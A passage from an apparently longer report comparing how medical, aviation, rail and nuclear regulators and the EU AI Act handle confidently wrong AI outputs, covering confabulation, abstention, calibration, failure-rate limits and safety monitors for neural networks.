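The FDA's advice on equivocal results predates modern neural networks. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers AI-enabled devices from design to use in clinics. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the guidance applies to the main types of application that manufacturers submit before selling a device. The draft offers recommendations and example documents but sets no maximum error rate.

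DLA Piper's *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (2025) lists the guidance's main concerns as transparency, bias, data quality, human factors, changes to the software and cybersecurity. The FDA wants users to learn from the labelling what the model's inputs and outputs are, how well it performed and where it is known to be unreliable. It also encourages manufacturers to plan how they will detect a decline in performance once the device is in use.

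The draft asks manufacturers to report confidence intervals with their performance results. These intervals show how precisely a study measured average performance, but a doctor cannot use them to tell which patient's result is doubtful. If a device shows a confidence score for each patient, its manufacturer would need separate evidence that the score is calibrated and that doctors interpret it correctly.

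For an abstaining device, the 2007 guidance explains how to count withheld results in a study, and the new draft complements it by extending the manufacturer's attention to the user and the years after approval. A rise in the share of withheld results would be one of the easiest changes to monitor, because the manufacturer can measure it without a diagnosis to compare with. The manufacturer would detect a rise in confident errors only by following up patients with unflagged results.

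### Confidently wrong text

A language model that drafts a medical report can make dozens of statements in the same fluent style, any of which may be false. The voluntary *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such errors "confabulation", which it defines as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". It warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

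"Confidently" here describes the wording, not a probability above a threshold. A sentence may read as certain even though the model gave it a low probability. Abstention would require a reliable score for each statement, and even then a tumour missing from the report would have no score, just as a pedestrian missed by an object detector has none.

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can fall outside device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Confabulation makes this condition harder to meet in practice, because a model can also invent the reasons and references that a clinician would check. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which only advises the agency, discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025.

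The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has been working with manufacturers to examine the problem in a programme called AI Airlock. The first group of products included software that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a language model that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

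The MHRA's rules already cover harm from wrong text if the software counts as a medical device. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices in use and must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. That deadline starts only when somebody notices the error, and a plausible false sentence in a patient's notes may be copied from one document to the next for years before then.

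## How transport and nuclear regulators treat confidently wrong outputs

The FDA authorised IDx-DR after weighing the cases it missed against the benefits of wider screening, whereas aviation regulators set a maximum rate for each type of failure based on the harm it could cause. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls for an "inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and the severity of its effect. The limit is therefore usually stricter for false instrument readings than for blank displays, because pilots may act on a false reading.

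### Blank displays and false displays

The table gives the limits for large aeroplanes. The development assurance level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the software.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
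| Major | Much higher workload, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) | D |

An attitude display shows pilots whether the aircraft is level, climbing or banking. Guidance on cockpit displays classifies the loss of both main attitude displays as major or hazardous, because pilots flying in cloud would notice at once and turn to a standby instrument. It classifies the same false attitude on both main displays as catastrophic, because the pilots may follow them into the ground. The allowed probability of this failure is 100 to 10,000 times lower than for the loss of both main displays. Losing every attitude display, including the standby, is also catastrophic, because nothing remains to replace them.

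Railway engineers similarly distinguish "right-side" failures, such as a signal stuck at red, from "wrong-side" failures, such as a green signal in front of an occupied track.

When a classifier abstains, information is missing rather than misleading, and regulators often allow missing information to occur more frequently. Suppose a camera system warns pilots of other aircraft. If missing an aircraft without flagging a problem is classed as hazardous and losing the function is classed as major, the permitted rate of losses is 100 times that of unflagged misses. But abstentions count as losses even on images the system would have read correctly. At one image per second, a system that abstains on 1% of images gives no answer 36 times an hour, while the limit is one loss per 100,000 hours.

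The requirement therefore has to specify how long an interruption must last to count as a loss. If five consecutive abstentions count as a loss and abstentions are independent, a loss will begin about once every 2.8 million hours. But abstentions in haze are not independent, so a single hazy afternoon could produce hundreds of losses.

### Inputs outside the training data

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines a camera system of this kind. The report comes from a project that EASA ran in 2020 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of flight control software, and it does not bind EASA. In one example, a network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. The training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part.

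The report relies on "learning assurance", which means evidence that the team chose its data and trained the model properly, and tested how well the model performs on new inputs. The result is a bound on the average error in service, equal to the error measured during development plus a margin for unseen inputs. The bound holds only if the development data and the inputs in service come from the same distribution.

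That condition is hard to check for images. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, too many for most statistical tests. Cima and colleagues suggest reducing each image to a few measurements, such as brightness, contrast and the altitude at which the camera took it, and comparing these with the same measurements from the training data. A difference in the measurements shows that the images differ, but two sets of photographs can have matching measurements and still show different kinds of aircraft.

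They also warn against treating the problem as solved once images have been normalised. Software can brighten a dark photograph to the usual level, but it cannot restore detail the camera did not record. The system should therefore keep track of the original brightness.

A safety monitor is an alternative to proving that the network works. The industry standard ASTM F3269-17 describes a monitor that watches a complex function and switches to a simple, well-tested one when needed, much like the doer, checker and fallback pattern. EASA does not recognise this standard as an acceptable means of compliance, and Cima and colleagues reject the approach as a general substitute for guarantees on the function itself.

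Their main objection is that the monitor's task is difficult, because it has to detect an aircraft itself to notice that a traffic detector has missed it. A team able to build such a monitor could probably make a more reliable system by putting the same capability into the detector. The fallback may also be difficult, because a taxiing aircraft can stop easily but may not be safe standing on a runway. Even a perfect monitor only reports the detector's failures and doesn't make them less frequent.

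The objection is convincing for a monitor that uses the same images, but weaker where a different sensor can do the checking, such as a receiver for the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. Cima and colleagues would still assign a high assurance level to the network, its input check and the software that tracks aircraft over time as a group, and would not lower it even with a separate monitor. They leave open whether future work could justify some credit for such monitors.

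### Confidence as a sensor reading

Cima and colleagues treat a neural network as a sensor whose readings contain errors. A network can also learn to output an estimate of its own uncertainty, but they point out that the estimate is meaningful only if the input resembles the training data. A separate check therefore has to confirm that it does before anyone uses the estimate.

For familiar inputs, they require careful analysis of calibration, which is often poor in modern networks. Their formal definition is flawed when there are more than two classes, because it counts a prediction as correct only if the true class received a probability above 0.5. In one of their examples, the network predicts "fixed-wing" with a probability of 0.4, which would count as incorrect even if the object were a fixed-wing aircraft. A team should use the ordinary definition and count how often the predicted class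 is right.

Calibration matters most when tracking software combines several images. Suppose that "no aircraft" and "aircraft" start at even odds and that each of three successive images gives "no aircraft" a probability of 90%. If the tracker treats the images as independent, the odds of "no aircraft" become 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. But if the same patch of haze hid an aircraft in all three images, the second and third add no information, and the tracker should have stayed at 90% instead of becoming almost certain of a wrong answer.

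Cima and colleagues distinguish two patterns of error over time. An isolated fault may disappear when a single pixel changes, so the output for the next image is likely to be correct. Where training data are sparse or the task is harder, errors tend to come in long runs, which violate the assumptions of standard tracking methods. Cima and colleagues want developers to look for these problem areas by measuring errors separately under different operating conditions. They leave Bayesian estimates of uncertainty, the Exeter group's subject, to future work.

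### What EASA's concept paper asks for

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people and systems whose decisions or actions people can override. It shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect, but it is not binding.

Like IEC 61508, conventional aviation safety assessments rely on rigorous software development and calculate failure probabilities only for hardware and input data. For machine-learned software, EASA also requires the developer to list the ways the module can fail, describe how each could be detected, and conservatively estimate its probability from performance tests when the assessment is quantitative. The developer would list a wrong class and a missing output separately because their effects differ.

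Test results are usually error rates per image, while the failure limits are per flight hour. Suppose a traffic detector misreads 0.1% of the development images and the margin for unseen images is another 0.1 percentage points. It will misread up to 0.2% of images on average, or about seven an hour at one image per second. If the limit is one failure in 100,000 hours, the tracker and other later processing must let no more than one in 720,000 of these misreadings cause a failure. EASA expects developers to show how much this processing helps. It also asks them to find where high errors occur, because the bound is only an average.

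EASA allows, but does not require, developers to feed a module's uncertainty estimates into monitoring functions, which then contribute to the safety case. Developers must list the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatory or epistemic. They must reduce aleatory uncertainty, such as sensor noise, as far as is practical and allow for what remains. EASA addresses epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, which means better data and a better definition of the operating conditions.

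That division works if the developers know which data are missing. As Young's example of the two conditions showed, a million more images from familiar conditions may provide no information about an unfamiliar one. EASA requires the added data to be "appropriate", but a team may learn which data were appropriate only after a failure.

The module has an operational design domain, the conditions it was built for, and the system around it has a wider operational domain. A monitor has to detect inputs outside either domain. If an input is outside only the module's domain, another function must take over and deliver the intended behaviour. If it is also outside the system's domain, that behaviour is no longer possible, so EASA expects alerts and procedures that keep the aircraft safe. For example, a system whose traffic detector was built for daylight might switch to radar at dusk, and alert the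 pilots that traffic detection is unavailable if the radar fails too.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that developers have to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain, with no critical gaps. If eight conditions, such as altitude and visibility, each have five ranges, there are 390,625 combinations. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination would take nearly 1.2 billion images without an error. Some combinations never occur, but developers still need a defensible way to group the rest. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that developers have no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a framework.

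For now, EASA's strictest limit excludes modules whose learned parts need assurance level A or B, or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. Developers may not lower the level of items inside the module to avoid this limit. Because a hazardous failure normally requires level B, the severity assigned to an unflagged error can determine whether EASA will consider the module. In the earlier example, the traffic detector would be excluded if missing an aircraft without warning is classified as hazardous, even though losing the function is classified only as major.

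Once the system is in service, the developer must record enough data to detect a fall in performance or a change in operating conditions, and must set thresholds for action in advance. EASA also warns that if a safety assessment relies on two duplicated modules being independent, the developer should check that their errors are uncorrelated. The Florence group's paired classifiers did badly in this respect.

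### European rules still in preparation

EASA reported in 2023 that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product when the general rules do not cover it. Binding rules for the whole sector are taking longer.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among its main areas. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 02. Confidence outputs will therefore probably keep the role they have there, as an optional input to monitoring, and detecting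 inputs outside the limits of use will probably remain a central duty. The proposal is general, and later work will adapt it to aircraft, air traffic control and other domains.

Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed by September 2026, but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual domains. Waller dates this phase from 2024 to 2027 in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

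EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to systems that learn by trial and error, to symbolic AI, and to advanced automation with a remote operator or none. Abstention is harder to use when the operator is remote or absent, because nobody on board can take over a case the system declines.

### The FAA and the joint industry standard

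The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is further from detailed requirements. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring AI safety. Until one exists, the FAA wants to apply its existing rules except where they prove inadequate. Those rules require any aircraft system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, so the distinction between missing and misleading information also applies to a learned module.

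The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. This matters because test results apply only to the version tested. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and develop its methods from experience. It cites one precedent, ACAS X, a newer generation of collision avoidance systems that uses weighted risk models engineers developed through machine learning.

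The roadmap also states that AI is a tool and cannot be responsible for anything. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility moves to the system's designer. The designer therefore cannot simply assume that the pilot will catch a confidently wrong output. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA also planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early in development.

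Both regulators look to a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation. An earlier report by the committee concluded that traditional development assurance alone could not provide enough confidence in machine learning. The committee's planned standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) sets out a development process for learned modules that do not change in service. EASA's concept paper still described it as unfinished in 2024. A process standard can specify how a team should define operating conditions, manage data and verify a model, but the tolerable rate of misleading outputs still has to come from the aircraft's safety assessment.

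### Nuclear plants and the missing failure rate

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sets out principles and is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. It is the first of its kind from international regulators, according to ONR's *New paper shares international principles for regulating AI in the nuclear sector* (2024).

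The three regulators see no current way to quantify how often an AI component will fail. They add that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. They conclude that if the component must be trustworthy, the trust may have to come from the architecture around it.

EASA takes a different view and asks for conservative estimates of failure probabilities, though it concedes that linking them to safety analysis is "challenging". The reliability statisticians would also object to the nuclear regulators' wording, since 3,000 representative cases without an error do support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate. But a classifier for nuclear accidents would have to be trained and tested mostly on simulated accidents, which may not be representative, because there have been so few real ones. The nuclear regulators' caution therefore seems justified for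 rare emergencies but too broad for routine work such as inspecting welds, where a plant can collect thousands of real examples.

The regulators group AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does without human involvement. When engineers use AI to help design a safety system, they have time to check its output, but an undetected error could still have serious effects, so the checking must be robust. When AI helps to control or protect a reactor, people may not have time to check its output, so either the AI must work properly or a more reliable system must deal with its failures.

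One protection is to limit what the AI can do. If it recommends a valve setting and a conventional controller permits only settings that are safe in every condition, a confidently wrong recommendation may waste energy but cannot cause an accident. This method is less useful for a classifier that reports "fire" or "no fire", because neither answer is safe in every case. A plant that uses such a classifier needs a detector or barrier that does not rely on it.

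The regulators recommend several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on a single layer, and prefer simple technology wherever it is sufficient. They also give an example of how AI can increase risk even when it isn't part of a safety system. An AI program recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then shuts down unexpectedly more often. This leads to more reactor shutdowns and more demands on the protection system. If these demands rise from one to three a year and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands, the expected time between failures drops from 10,000 years to about 3,300.

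The paper discusses uncertainty displays and alarms mainly as aids for operators. Operators normally trust their instruments because the instruments behave predictably and faults are usually easy to see. With AI, operators may second-guess every output or stop checking altogether. The regulators suggest that new systems may need to show uncertainty and raise an alarm when performance becomes questionable. Such an alarm depends on a monitor detecting the problem, so it does not replace the independent protections.

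### Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems. It does not set failure rates by severity. Three of its articles bear directly on confidently wrong outputs:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the measures used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Users must be able to interpret the output.
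- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, and developers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve it.

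The Act leaves the choice of accuracy measure largely open, which matters for systems that abstain. In the example of 10,000 cases, the classifier is right in 98.9% of the cases it answers but only 89% of all cases. A supplier that declared only the first figure would give users a poor idea of how often the fallback is needed. The instructions should also state coverage and the error rate in difficult conditions such as fog.

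Article 14 mentions automation bias, but making people aware of it may not be enough. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a warning did not stop clinicians from misreading abstentions. EASA (2026) also says that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The Tempe operator was formally responsible for braking but was looking at a phone.

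None of the three articles requires a confidence score for each output. A supplier might use a score to help users interpret results or to trigger a fail-safe response, but a poorly calibrated score could make results harder to interpret.

Under the original timetable, these requirements would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. According to the Council of the EU, the European Commission proposed in 2025 to link the start date to the availability of standards and other support. The 2026 amendments instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

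Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, oversight and robustness through EASA's specifications and on EASA's timetable. Similar arrangements cover road vehicles, for which ISO/PAS 8800 offers technical guidance.

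### Whether a module's own confidence counts as evidence

EASA gives confidence scores the clearest role, by letting them feed monitors that support the safety case. Cima and colleagues add that the input must be familiar and the calibration must be checked. The nuclear regulators would have uncertainty shown to operators but rely on independent systems for protection. The FAA's existing rules leave the designer to show that the whole system is safe. The AI Act requires developers to declare accuracy, which describes many outputs rather than one. These positions are all compatible with using a score to decide when to abstain, but none supports a safety case that treats a stated probability of 99% as proof that an output has a 1% chance of being wrong.

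The practical disagreement is over how much credit to give a confidence check. Suppose a traffic detector would miss an aircraft once in 1,000 flight hours, and a check based on its confidence withholds 900 of 1,000 such errors in a test. The 95% lower bound on the share caught is about 88%, so unflagged misses would occur at most about once in 8,500 hours, taking the original miss rate as known. A team could use this figure in the kind of assessment EASA describes. Cima and colleagues would not lower the detector's assurance level because of it, and the nuclear regulators would still want a separate system to handle the remaining misses.

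The 88% figure comes from counting errors, so it does not depend on calibration. But at one miss per 1,000 hours, collecting 1,000 real errors would take a million flight hours. So the team would have to use simulated flights or deliberately difficult images, then show that the check catches the same share of errors in ordinary service.
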